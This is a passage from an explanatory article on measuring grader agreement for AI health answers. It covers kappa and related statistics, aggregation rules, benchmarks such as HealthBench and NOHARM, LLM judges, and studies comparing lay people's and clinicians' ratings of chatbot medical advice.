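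This result is strong evidence against using kappa for tasks like judging bars. It applies less well to harm flags, because Zhao and colleagues give graders full credit for agreeing correctly on the common label. That credit is appropriate for measuring whether doctors can agree that an answer is fine. But a safety team mostly wants to know whether doctors can agree on which answers are dangerous, and for that purpose the credit outweighs everything else in the score. In the German data, AC1 was 0.88 even though the flags were distributed just as random flags would be.

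A better remedy is to report agreement on each label separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed. Positive agreement is the chance that a second grader flags an answer that the first flagged, and negative agreement is the chance that the second passes an answer that the first passed. In the German data these were 5.9% and 94.3%. The two figures are harder to misread than any single coefficient, and calculating them requires no assumptions about how graders guess.

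*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends an alternative to kappa, such as AC1, once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. Harm grading is far past that point, since 94% of the German physicians' marks were passes. Researchers can instead keep kappa and test graders on a set of answers chosen to include many harmful ones. Kappa will then be higher, but it will measure agreement only on that set. The graders in the table above would have a kappa of 0.81 on a test set in which half the answers were harmful, but 0.14 on everyday traffic in which one in a hundred was.

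The choice of statistic can change which group of graders looks more reliable. Pfohl and colleagues asked physicians and health equity specialists whether answers contained any bias. The physicians agreed with each other much more than the specialists did when measured by Randolph's kappa (0.74 against 0.40), but the specialists were slightly ahead on Krippendorff's alpha (0.12 against 0.09), a difference within the margin of error. The physicians flagged bias less often, so they had more chances to agree that there was none.

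### Scores on a scale

For scores, such as 1 to 5 for safety, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

intraclass correlation = (variance between answers) / (variance between answers + error variance)

The intraclass correlation has several versions, and the result can depend heavily on what counts as error. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, give an invented example in which three judges rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. The judges rank the counsellors identically, but the first always scores them two points higher than the second, and the second two points higher than the third. The intraclass correlation is 1.00 if these constant gaps don't count as error, and 0.18 if they do.

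They advise ignoring constant gaps between judges when the decision depends on each item's average over the same judges, and counting them when different judges rate different items. Health answers are often graded the second way. In the study by Mingole and colleagues, for example, only one of nine physicians graded each answer, so its mark depended partly on how strict that physician was, and one mark per answer isn't enough to calculate how much.

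Researchers must also choose whether to report the reliability of a single grader or that of the panel's average. If a single grader has a reliability of 0.1, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 50 such graders a reliability of 0.85. A crowd of lay people can therefore produce very stable averages even when any two of them hardly agree.

The intraclass correlation has its own version of the rare-label problem. Tinsley and Weiss describe judges who gave nearly everyone a 4 or a 5. The judges' scores were close together, but reliability was low because scores varied so little from one person rated to the next. As chatbots improve and most answers earn top marks, the intraclass correlation will tend to fall even if graders are just as careful.

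### Agreement between lay people and experts

All of these statistics can describe agreement within one group, but whether lay people and clinicians agree with each other is a separate matter.

Researchers commonly measure agreement by averaging each group's scores for each answer and correlating the averages. The correlation can be high even if one group consistently scores answers higher than the other. Suppose doctors' average safety scores for five answers are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and lay people's averages are one point higher for each answer. The correlation is 1.00, but if an answer needs 3.5 to pass, the doctors pass two of the five and the lay people pass four. A developer who replaced doctors with cheaper lay graders because of this correlation would release two answers that the doctors had failed.

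Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a measure that does register the gap. They call it cross-kappa, and it works like Krippendorff's alpha except that every pair of marks has one from each group:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups) / (expected disagreement between groups)

Observed disagreement is the average gap between lay and expert marks on the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average gap across all pairs of lay and expert marks, including pairs from different answers. If the gaps are squared and each average mark is treated as a single mark, the five answers above have an observed disagreement of 1 and an expected disagreement of 2. Cross-kappa is therefore 0.5, even though the correlation is perfect.

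Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo compared agreement within and between groups using four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For contentment, raters agreed fairly well within Mexico City (0.45) and within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but agreement between the two cities was −0.03. Each group had a consistent idea of what contentment looks like, but the two ideas were apparently unrelated. Doctors and lay people could likewise agree among themselves about which answers are "harmful" but differ from each other, and a study that reported agreement only within each group would miss the difference.

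Low agreement between groups can also come from noise within them. For awe, cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but raters within each city hardly agreed either (0.12 in both). Charles Spearman proposed a correction for this kind of noise in 1904, and Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo adapt it:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

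For awe, the corrected figure is 0.69, so people in the two cities saw awe in much the same faces once the noise is removed. The correction is useful for lay graders, who are likely to be noisier than clinicians, because it separates real differences in their judgment from inconsistent grading.

Normalised cross-kappa becomes unreliable when agreement within a group is close to zero, as it was for the German physicians' harm flags. Suppose the physicians' own agreement is 0.002 and a lay panel's is 0.10. A cross-kappa of 0.01 then normalises to about 0.7, and one of 0.02 to about 1.4, which is impossible for a true correlation. The doctors therefore have to agree at least somewhat with each other before this method can show whether lay people agree with them about harm.

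Lay people may not share a view. *GRASP* (2023), a framework for finding groups with a distinct perspective, divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared perspective. In one of its datasets, the ratio for raters aged 30 to 50 from one world region was 0.60, so these raters agreed with outsiders more than with each other. If a lay panel had a similar ratio, the phrase "the lay view" of an answer would be misleading.

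#### Lay flags against an expert reference

When the goal is to catch errors, it is often clearer to treat the experts' verdicts as correct and score lay graders against them. Sensitivity is the share of answers experts flag that lay graders also flag, and specificity is the share of answers experts pass that lay graders also pass.

Suppose experts flag 50 of 1,000 answers as dangerous. A lay grader flags 20 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so her sensitivity is 40% and her specificity is 90%. She agrees with the experts on 87.5% of the answers despite missing 30 of the 50 dangerous ones, while a grader who flagged nothing would agree with them on 95%.

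Sensitivity is also the closest measurable proxy for d, the share of wrong answers that users catch. It is imperfect because a grader looking for errors is probably more suspicious than a worried person who wants an answer.

Both figures are only as reliable as the reference. If we treat one German physician's flags as the truth, a colleague scored against them has a sensitivity of 5.9% and a specificity of 94.3%, the same as the positive and negative agreement above. A lay person with a sensitivity of 6% would therefore be doing as well as a specialist, even though the figure looks very low. The study can't provide the lay figure because its patients rated empathy and usefulness, not harm. Any comparison of lay people with experts should also compare experts with each other.

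*Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project* compares what dog owners report with what vets recorded. For each kind of condition, it gives the numbers of agreements and disagreements as well as percent agreement, kappa and AC1, so a reader who distrusts one statistic can look at another. Studies of chatbot answers could easily report lay–expert comparisons this way too.

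### One flag or a majority

A study has to combine a panel's marks into a single verdict on each answer. Under any-vote aggregation, an answer counts as harmful if at least one grader flags it. Under majority vote, more than half must flag it. In the German counts, 16% of the answers were potentially harmful by any-vote and 1% by majority vote, while 5.7% of the individual marks were flags. All three figures are legitimate summaries of the same 300 marks, so a harm rate means little unless the study also gives the rule and the size of the panel.

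Pfohl and colleagues found that any-vote increased both the rates of bias and the differences between groups of graders, while majority vote reduced them.

People tend to trust majorities because independent errors cancel out. But that works only if each grader is more likely than not to be right about the case in question, and harm is often hard to spot. Say that each of three graders notices a harmful answer 30% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 3% of the time, independently of the others. For 1,000 answers of which 20 are harmful:

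| Rule | Harmful answers flagged (of 20) | Harmless answers flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 6 | 29 |
| Any of three | 13 | 86 |
| Majority of three | 4 | 3 |

Majority voting catches fewer harmful answers than a single grader would, but very few of its flags are false, which is useful if each flag leads to expensive retraining. The any-vote rule, which flags an answer if any grader does, is better for a first search, provided that somebody then checks the 99 flagged answers to find the 13 harmful ones.

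Pfohl and colleagues report a case in which a minority of graders was right. A Google model repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five health equity specialists flagged it, so a majority vote in either group would have cleared the answer.

Under an any-vote rule, larger panels flag more answers. If each grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, a panel of three will flag about 9% of them, and a panel of 30 will flag about 60%. Lay graders cost less than doctors, so lay panels will often be larger, and an any-vote comparison would then make lay people look more alarmed than they are.

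Majority voting is a poor way to combine lay graders' reports of how they understood an answer. Suppose an answer misleads one reader in five, and five lay graders read it. The chance that at least three of them misread it is about 6%, so the majority would nearly always rate the answer as clear. If a million people read that answer, 200,000 of them would be misled. Disagreement among graders about what an answer told them to do is therefore information that a safety team needs. The share of graders who went wrong estimates m, the rate at which correct answers lead to wrong acts, more directly than a single verdict on the answer does.

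### Agreement and being right

Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement between graders is usually called reliability, while agreement with a gold standard is called validity. All the coefficients above measure reliability unless one set of grades is the gold standard.

Graders can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Three clinicians would probably all pass the hoarse man's answer, despite its vague "if it persists". If they also agreed on every other answer, their kappa would be 1, even if most patients went on waiting for months. The clinicians' shared training leads them to agree and to miss the same problems, so adding a fourth clinician wouldn't help much.

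Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo warn that high agreement may only reflect a panel of similar people, and that a crowd that agrees much more than trusted annotators do may be colluding or following oversimplified guidelines. For example, a developer could raise agreement on harm by telling graders to flag only answers that give a wrong drug dose, but the graders would then pass answers that leave out a warning sign.

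Low agreement is just as ambiguous. For example, a pharmacist, a paediatrician and a GP might grade the same 100 answers. The pharmacist flags one for a drug interaction, the paediatrician flags another for an unsafe dose in infants, and the GP flags a third for leaving out a symptom of meningitis. Because their flags don't overlap, Fleiss's kappa is slightly below zero, yet all three flags could be correct. Pfohl and colleagues similarly say that their own low agreement might be expected, given complex tasks and graders with different expertise and experience.

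Three false alarms would give the same kappa, so kappa can't be used to tell whether the flags in the German study were good catches or false alarms. One way to find out is to show each flag, with its reason, to the graders who passed the answer. If the GP looks at the drug interaction and says she hadn't thought of it, the flag was a good catch. If she says the interaction is harmless at that dose, the two graders have a medical disagreement, which they can check against the evidence. A lay grader's flag can go through the same process, except that a clinician can't refute a reason like "I thought this meant I could wait."

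## How AI health answers are graded today

Physicians grading for the main benchmarks of AI health answers usually check whether an answer contains what it should and whether anything in it could hurt someone. They have nowhere to record how a reader understood the answer, such as that she took it to mean she could wait to seek care. Depending on the design, physicians either decide on the right content beforehand or judge the finished answer. Often only one or two of them see each item, and LLM judges increasingly do the marking.

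### Physicians' criteria

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer to the woman with the sore calf might gain points for asking about recent travel and lose them for telling her to keep running. OpenAI released a large set of physicians' marks, so outsiders can see how consistently physicians apply such criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, from 186 physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each mark records whether a physician judged that an answer met one of 34 criteria.

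A case is one answer paired with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the marks were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on only about 35% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly a little under 0.4. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement is a tie, with no majority to suggest which mark was right.

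How strictly each physician grades explains almost none of the disagreement. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowers the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being graded accounts for another 15.8% of the variation in marks, but much less of the variation in disagreement. The remaining 81.8% of the variation in marks comes from the particular case or from physicians' own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate these two, because no physician marked the same case twice.

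Missing information in the question was the best predictor found of disagreement between graders. Other physicians had already labelled some of the questions by their source of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. So physicians seem able to agree on how a chatbot should handle a question that medicine can't settle, but disagree more often when they don't know enough about the person asking. Even so, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause.

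This matters for self-diagnosis because lay people often leave out such context, as the woman with the calf problem did when she left out her flight. Physicians also disagreed most about whether an answer had sought enough context (30.0%), and next most about emergency referrals (25.8%). The rates varied fairly little between topics, with the lowest at 19.2%. But a person at home most needs graders to be right about whether to send somebody to an emergency department, and physicians agree on this less than usual.

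### Specialists' ratings of possible actions

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician thought to list it for that question. Medical advice can be bad in endless ways, so any list will miss most of them.

One response is to write a much longer list. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist about a patient, with details altered for privacy. Eight language models then made 17,278 suggestions, both sensible and harmful, for what a doctor might do in these cases. A physician merged the duplicates with help from two models, which left 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular urine test or starting a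 particular antibiotic.

Three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. The rating determines what counts as an error:

| Rating | Meaning | Error and severity |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out: mild, moderate, severe |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it: mild, moderate, severe |

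An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops to a lower tier. An LLM judge then identifies which of the listed actions each chatbot's answer recommends and looks up their ratings.

This design works well for finding omissions. A grader who reads a fluent answer may not notice that it never mentions an essential test, but here the test is already on the list. In the mid-2026 results, which cover 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The tools for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so following even the worst model was safer.

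The raters also agreed well. For options they considered appropriate or inappropriate, all three ratings fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time. This is a loose measure, but the agreement still looks much better than in HealthBench or among the German physicians who flagged harm almost at random. One likely reason is that a specific action is easier to judge than a page of prose. Another is that reviewers filled in missing details or made small changes to the recommendations in 61% of the cases. If missing information makes physicians disagree, supplying it should improve agreement, but a person asking an AI about her own symptoms has no reviewer to fill in what she leaves out.

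A lay person's question would also look very different from the benchmark's. In one example case, a doctor asks whether a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma can continue immunotherapy after a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug. The stronger of two sample answers advises cancelling the next dose, and the weaker one advises going ahead with extra medication and a slower drip. A lay person would rarely have to make this decision alone.

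Wu and colleagues say their harm rates describe this set of cases, not how often harm occurs in the real world. Their unanimity rule lowers the severe rate, while the LLM judge raises it because it often counts an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. They suggest such an omission may do little harm if a doctor fills the gap with her own judgement. A lay reader is less able to do that, so a rate that overstates harm for doctors could be about right for patients. But the benchmark also gives full credit for recommendations that a lay reader would misunderstand, which understates the harm to patients.

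Wu and colleagues also gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each and had them write management plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but they left many of the model's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had included all of them, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model. They may have had reasons for leaving some out. Still, if trained physicians trying to write a complete plan omit good advice, a score for what an answer contains is an unreliable guide to what any reader will take from it.

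### Answers to everyday questions

Two studies had physicians read finished answers to questions more like those the public asks. One, by Mingole and colleagues, was a competition at Penn State. By the researchers' cut-offs, 76.2% of the 212 answers were valid, but only 67.3% were not harmful.

At most 23.8% of the answers were invalid, but 32.7% were harmful, so at least 8.9% (about 19 answers) were both valid and harmful. This may be because the physicians' evaluation form has different criteria for validity and harm. The validity criteria are accuracy, relevance, currency, consistency with established facts, and coverage of the important points. The harm criteria are bad effects on users, invented or distorted information, and failure to recognise the limits of the chatbot's knowledge. An answer could therefore be mostly right but still do harm by inventing one detail or stating a guess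 as fact.

The cut-offs also contribute to the overlap. On both scales, 3 means "average", but Mingole and colleagues counted a 3 for validity as valid and a 3 for harm as harmful. An answer that a physician rated 3 on both scales would therefore have counted as both valid and harmful. They don't report how many of the overlapping answers were rated this way.

The figures also don't show that people who diagnose themselves face a one-in-three chance of harm. Participants could pose as patients or as medical professionals. The median validity score was 4 in both groups, but the median harm score was 1 for the patients' questions and 3 for the professionals'. Mingole and colleagues suspect that the physicians judged answers for clinicians more severely. The researchers also offered $1,000 to the participant whose entries got the highest harm ratings, which gave people a reason to look for dangerous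 answers.

The participants, mostly students and mostly from computer science departments, also graded the answers. They had to check each answer against at least one credible online source, say whether it was accurate or misleading, and explain any harm they saw. This gave the researchers a lay verdict and a physician's verdict on the same answers, but they did not report how often the two matched. That comparison would have been informative, although the participants, unlike most users, had just looked up the answer and knew there was a prize for finding harm.

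In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions, mostly taken from search engine suggestions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" For each question, one physician judged all four answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An answer was acceptable if it was as good as one a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe, meaning they could harm a patient who acted on them.

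The comparison between chatbots is fair because the same physician judged all four answers to a question, so a strict physician would have marked every chatbot down. The rates are less certain because only one physician graded each answer. They are also out of date, since all four chatbots have had several successors.

The study's categories are more useful than its percentages because several concern the reader, so physicians can grade an answer on how easily a patient could misread it if someone asks them to. Physicians could mark an answer down for poor writing if it used language a typical patient wouldn't understand or put a critical point at the very end, where the patient was unlikely to see it. The answer about the calf had this second fault.

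The experts rarely found faults, and poor writing was the least common. The answers may have been clear, since chatbots write fluently, or the experts may have known too much about the subject to notice what would confuse a patient. There is no way to tell without patients' readings of the same answers.

In other cases the physicians anticipated well what a lay reader might not know. Several chatbots recommended fluids for a child with mucus or constipation without warning that infants shouldn't have water. Many adults wouldn't see the danger, and according to the commentary on one such answer, nobody should treat it as obvious, because infants have died after their caregivers gave them water. The physicians also caught answers in which a chatbot accepted the user's own diagnosis. When asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o suggested ways to relieve it but didn't mention that back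 pain can be a sign of preterm labour. When asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, it didn't check that the object was a penny. A parent could mistake a button battery for a coin, and a swallowed button battery needs emergency removal.

The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history. Draelos and colleagues counted this only when it made the answer worse, because the chatbots almost never asked anything and the label would otherwise have applied to nearly every answer. The HealthBench graders were divided over answers where this information was missing. In the Draelos study, the physicians blamed the chatbot for not asking for it, which seems fair.

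### Language models as judges

Having physicians grade every new model is too slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLMs as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 studies from 2024 that used LLM judges for health tasks, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The judges scored qualities such as factual accuracy, completeness, safety, readability and empathy.

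Developers set up LLM judges to apply the clinicians' standard. Clinicians usually write the criteria, or at least supply examples of good marking. The developers then compare the judge's marks with clinicians' marks and adjust its instructions until the two agree well enough. Some also train the judge on the clinicians' scores. Agreement with clinicians counts as success at every step, so if the judge flags a problem the clinicians missed, that looks like an error. For example, if an LLM judge failed the hoarse man's answer because "if it persists" gives no number of weeks, and three clinicians had passed it, the developer would record a false alarm and might well adjust the judge to stop raising it.

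By this standard, LLM judges often do well. Across the 13 studies for which Li and colleagues compare agreement rates with experts, the median rate was 83%, and the median kappa across ten studies was 0.78. But experts disagree with each other, so how good a judge looks depends on how many of them it has to match. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar point about HealthBench, where physicians agreed with each other about as often as OpenAI's LLM judge agreed with them. A judge can't agree much more often than that with grades that are themselves inconsistent.

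Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, show that an AI grader can be trained to score more like physicians. They first gave three leading models the written rubrics from published studies of diagnosis and patient management. The models disagreed with the physicians and with each other, and on one task their average scores differed by up to 17 percentage points. So the rubrics alone did not capture how the physicians had marked. They then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. On the hardest rubric, its agreement with the physicians rose from 46% to 61%.

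PrecepTron learned what Buckley and colleagues call the panel's "latent preferences", including some that may be faults. When it gave top marks to a borderline diagnosis, they suggest, it might have been reproducing the physicians' leniency. They also propose replacing one panel's preferences with another's, such as generalists' with specialists'. The method doesn't seem to require a medically trained panel. In principle, a developer could train one judge on physicians' marks for correctness and another on lay readers' reports of what they would do, although lay reports might be so noisy that a few dozen examples wouldn't be enough.

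Matching a physician's verdict is also easier for an LLM judge than matching the physician's reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three LLM judges to check whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important, then compared the judges' explanations with clinicians' notes and criteria. In 8,725 comparisons, judge and clinician both called the answer incomplete. The omissions they identified matched fully in 24.6% of these comparisons, overlapped partly in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%.

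One of the questions was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician and the LLM judge both graded the answer incomplete, but for different reasons. The clinician noted that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The LLM judge marked it down for not saying when to stop exercising and get medical help, or which conditions make lifting unsafe. Both additions could help a pregnant reader. But a developer who saw only that the grades matched might revise the answer using the judge's explanation, and it would still lack the clinician's warning.

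The judges weren't good at telling complete answers from incomplete ones either. Given one of each, they would have scored the complete answer higher between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians who used these scores to choose which answers to read would still have had to read more than 90% of them to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

These results should be given somewhat less weight for several reasons. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models used as judges, also decided whether the explanations matched. All three judges are well behind today's best models. For the HealthBench questions, GPT-4.1 produced the reference verdicts by applying the clinicians' criteria, so some of the "clinician" verdicts came from a model. Two clinicians might not often name the same omission either, so the 24.6% should be compared with how often they do.

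The LLM judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested gave near-chance verdicts, whereas NOHARM's LLM judge agreed with physicians (kappa = 0.80) slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (0.78). The difference is probably due to the task. NOHARM's judge only has to find actions in the answer that specialists have already rated, while the judges in the other study mostly had to work out for themselves what was missing. LLM judges can apply clinicians' standards cheaply once someone has spelled them out, but the ones DeLucia and colleagues tested were poor at coming up with their own.

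When the judges called an answer incomplete and the clinicians disagreed, the most common reason was that the judge had flagged a gap the clinician thought inessential. This explained between half and four-fifths of such cases, depending on the rubric. The study counts these flags as errors because it uses the clinicians as the reference, but some of the gaps might still have mattered to a patient.

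Even with more LLM judges, grades still depend on whoever set the standard. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a panel of language models that produced 35 harm scores for each of 2,849 medical answers, or 99,715 in total. It also cites an earlier finding that absolute scores from different models barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04), even though each model was consistent with itself. The average of such scores is stable but may not be a valid measure of harm.

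### What lay people are asked

Lay people play little part in most of these designs. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research showing that the standard benchmarks also under-represent questions from patients.

An early exception was Google's Med-PaLM, one of the first language models adapted to medicine. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), five people without a medical background, all based in India, rated its answers to consumers' medical questions. They judged how well each answer addressed what the person seemed to be asking, and how helpful and actionable it was. Lay graders can reasonably judge these things because doing so doesn't require medical knowledge. But five people in one country can't represent users in general, and raters who found an answer actionable didn't have to say what they would do.

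| Design | What graders record | Graders per item | What lay people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench label set | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Usually two physicians | No marks |
| NOHARM | Benefit or harm of each possible action | Three physicians, then an LLM judge for the answers | Nothing |
| Mingole and colleagues | Validity, information quality, reasoning and harm, each from 0 to 5 | One physician | Questions, and verdicts that the paper doesn't compare with the physicians' |
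| Draelos and colleagues | Acceptable or problematic, with the type of fault | One physician | Common search questions |
| Med-PaLM's lay evaluation | Whether the answer fits the question's intent, and how helpful and actionable it is | Lay raters, from a pool of five | Ratings |

Researchers could ask lay graders, at fairly low cost, what they would do after reading an answer and how soon. The answers that Draelos and colleagues collected would suit this well because physicians have already sorted them into acceptable and problematic. Researchers could estimate m, the share of correct answers that still lead to a wrong action, from how often lay readers of the acceptable answers chose to wait when they should have sought care. They could estimate d, the share of wrong answers that users catch, from how often readers rejected the unsafe advice.

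## Studies in which clinicians and lay people judged the same AI answers

Several research teams have had lay people and clinicians rate the same AI answers, though none asked the lay readers how soon they would act. Lay people approved of many answers that clinicians had marked down as harmful or inaccurate, but in one comparison they reported problems far more often than physicians did. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies asked lay people about different things and showed them very different kinds of fault.

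### Whether lay people notice wrong answers

Armbruster and colleagues took 100 questions from a German website where patients write to doctors. Sixty-four patients, recruited at a hospital and at medical practices, rated ChatGPT's answers and the website doctors' answers without knowing which was which. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for empathy and for whether it would have helped them. Each answer got about 20 patient ratings. Three specialists scored the answers on the same two scales, and also scored correctness and said whether the advice was potentially harmful.

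Sixteen of ChatGPT's answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. On average, the specialists rated these answers 3.93 for usefulness and 3.84 for correctness, compared with 4.59 and 4.62 for the rest. The patients rated the flagged answers just as highly as the others. Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming and conclude that patients can't recognise dangerous advice by themselves.

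That conclusion is too strong, because nobody asked the patients whether any answer was correct or dangerous. A patient who doubted an answer could still have said that it would have helped. For nearly every flagged answer, only one of the three specialists objected, so patients who liked the answer agreed with the other two. The specialists' lower averages may come almost entirely from the one who objected. If the other two gave their usual 4.59 for usefulness, that specialist must have given about 2.6 for the average to be 3.93.

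The lone specialist may still have been right. Most flags concerned too much or too little testing or treatment, or a failure to tell the patient enough. Some depended on facts that few patients could know, such as that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

Patients' preferences did match safety when they compared the two sources. They rated ChatGPT's answers more useful than the website doctors' (4.04 against 2.98), and the specialists flagged the doctors' answers about three times as often (16.6% against about 5%). The match may be a coincidence, since patients also found ChatGPT much more empathetic, and people tend to like friendly answers. The study also excluded people who had difficulty understanding complex medical information, so its patients probably read better than many chatbot users.

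Shekar and colleagues asked lay people about correctness more directly. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, an American telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four physicians then said whether each answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. The researchers used these votes to pick 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and added 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. They ran three experiments with 100 people each. In the main one, 96 people passed the screening and rated ten answers each without knowing who had written them:

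| Lay ratings | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid (share saying yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Lay people rarely noticed low accuracy, rejecting 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones.

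But "low accuracy" is a harsh label for some of these answers. An answer was put in that group if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so the group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. A lay person who accepted one of those wasn't clearly mistaken.

The physicians also knew that they were grading AI, and this probably lowered their marks. Three of them went on to grade the HealthTap doctors' answers as well, again knowing the source, and scored the AI significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians graded both kinds of answer blind and found no significant difference. The paper's title presents it as excessive trust that lay people rated AI answers as highly as doctors' answers, yet physicians who didn't know the source did much the same. (The blind physicians were grading all 150 AI answers, so their verdict doesn't clear the low-accuracy group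 in particular.)

The doctors' answers were also untidily written. One, about taping a football player's fingers, contains several typos, and participants said they understood the doctors' answers less well than the AI's (3.97 against about 4.5). Participants may have preferred the AI's answers partly because the writing was tidier.

Lay people did much better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. The exchanges covered five problems: chest pain, a rash, headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. An AI tool wrote the chatbot's replies to order, ten of them accurate and five inaccurate. Participants said whether they thought each reply was accurate and whether they would follow it. Their verdicts on the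 inaccurate replies were:

| Inaccurate reply about | Accepted as accurate | Rejected | Would follow it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 41.7% | 3.71 |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 41.7% | 3.75 |
| Rash | 21.7% | 58.3% | 2.87 |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 71.3% | 2.54 |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 76.5% | 2.44 |

The remaining participants were neutral. Overall, participants rejected inaccurate replies 58% of the time and accurate ones 14% of the time. Depending on the reply, between 61.7% and 87.0% of participants accepted an accurate reply, and their average willingness to follow it ranged from 4.30 to 5.94.

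The wording of the replies helps explain why some errors were easier to catch. The heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, and most people are rightly suspicious of the word "never". The headache reply said the cause was probably just eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. A sensible relative might give the same advice, and more than a third of participants accepted it.

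In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants were least likely to reject the wrong replies about chest pain and headache, symptoms for which waiting can be very dangerous. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily when a symptom is widely known to be serious, such as chest pain, than when it is ambiguous, such as heartburn, but their figures for those two symptoms suggest the opposite. The chest pain and headache replies were also the only two inaccurate ones with a tentative tone, so hedging may have made them more believable. Five replies are too few to separate the effect of the tone from that of the symptom.

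Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which replies were accurate, and no clinician checked their labels, so this survey is not strictly a comparison with clinicians. Everyone saw the replies in the same order, so people may have grown more suspicious or more tired as they went. The survey is still valuable because it is the only study here in which lay people had to judge whether plainly wrong advice was accurate.

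### Ratings of mostly sound answers

A study can only show whether lay people catch bad answers if it includes some. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally reported no major harmful errors in the AI answers they checked, though there were occasional inaccuracies. High lay ratings in such studies may therefore be deserved.

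*Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (Maida, Mori and colleagues, 2025) is a small Italian study in which ten people aged 50 to 69 each wrote four questions about bowel cancer screening, which the researchers put to ChatGPT. Five experts rated the answers 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy on average. The ten lay people called them trustworthy in every case.

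The lay people could only say yes or no, while the experts had five points to choose from, so the lay people's approval may be less uncritical than it looks. An expert who gave an answer 4 out of 5 might also have said yes. The experts gave their lowest average for accuracy, 3.7, to answers about how to get started with screening, and the lay people still trusted every one of those. A yes/no question can't show whether they had mild doubts.

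*Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested newer chatbots on 30 posts from an online forum where people put questions to doctors. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written them:

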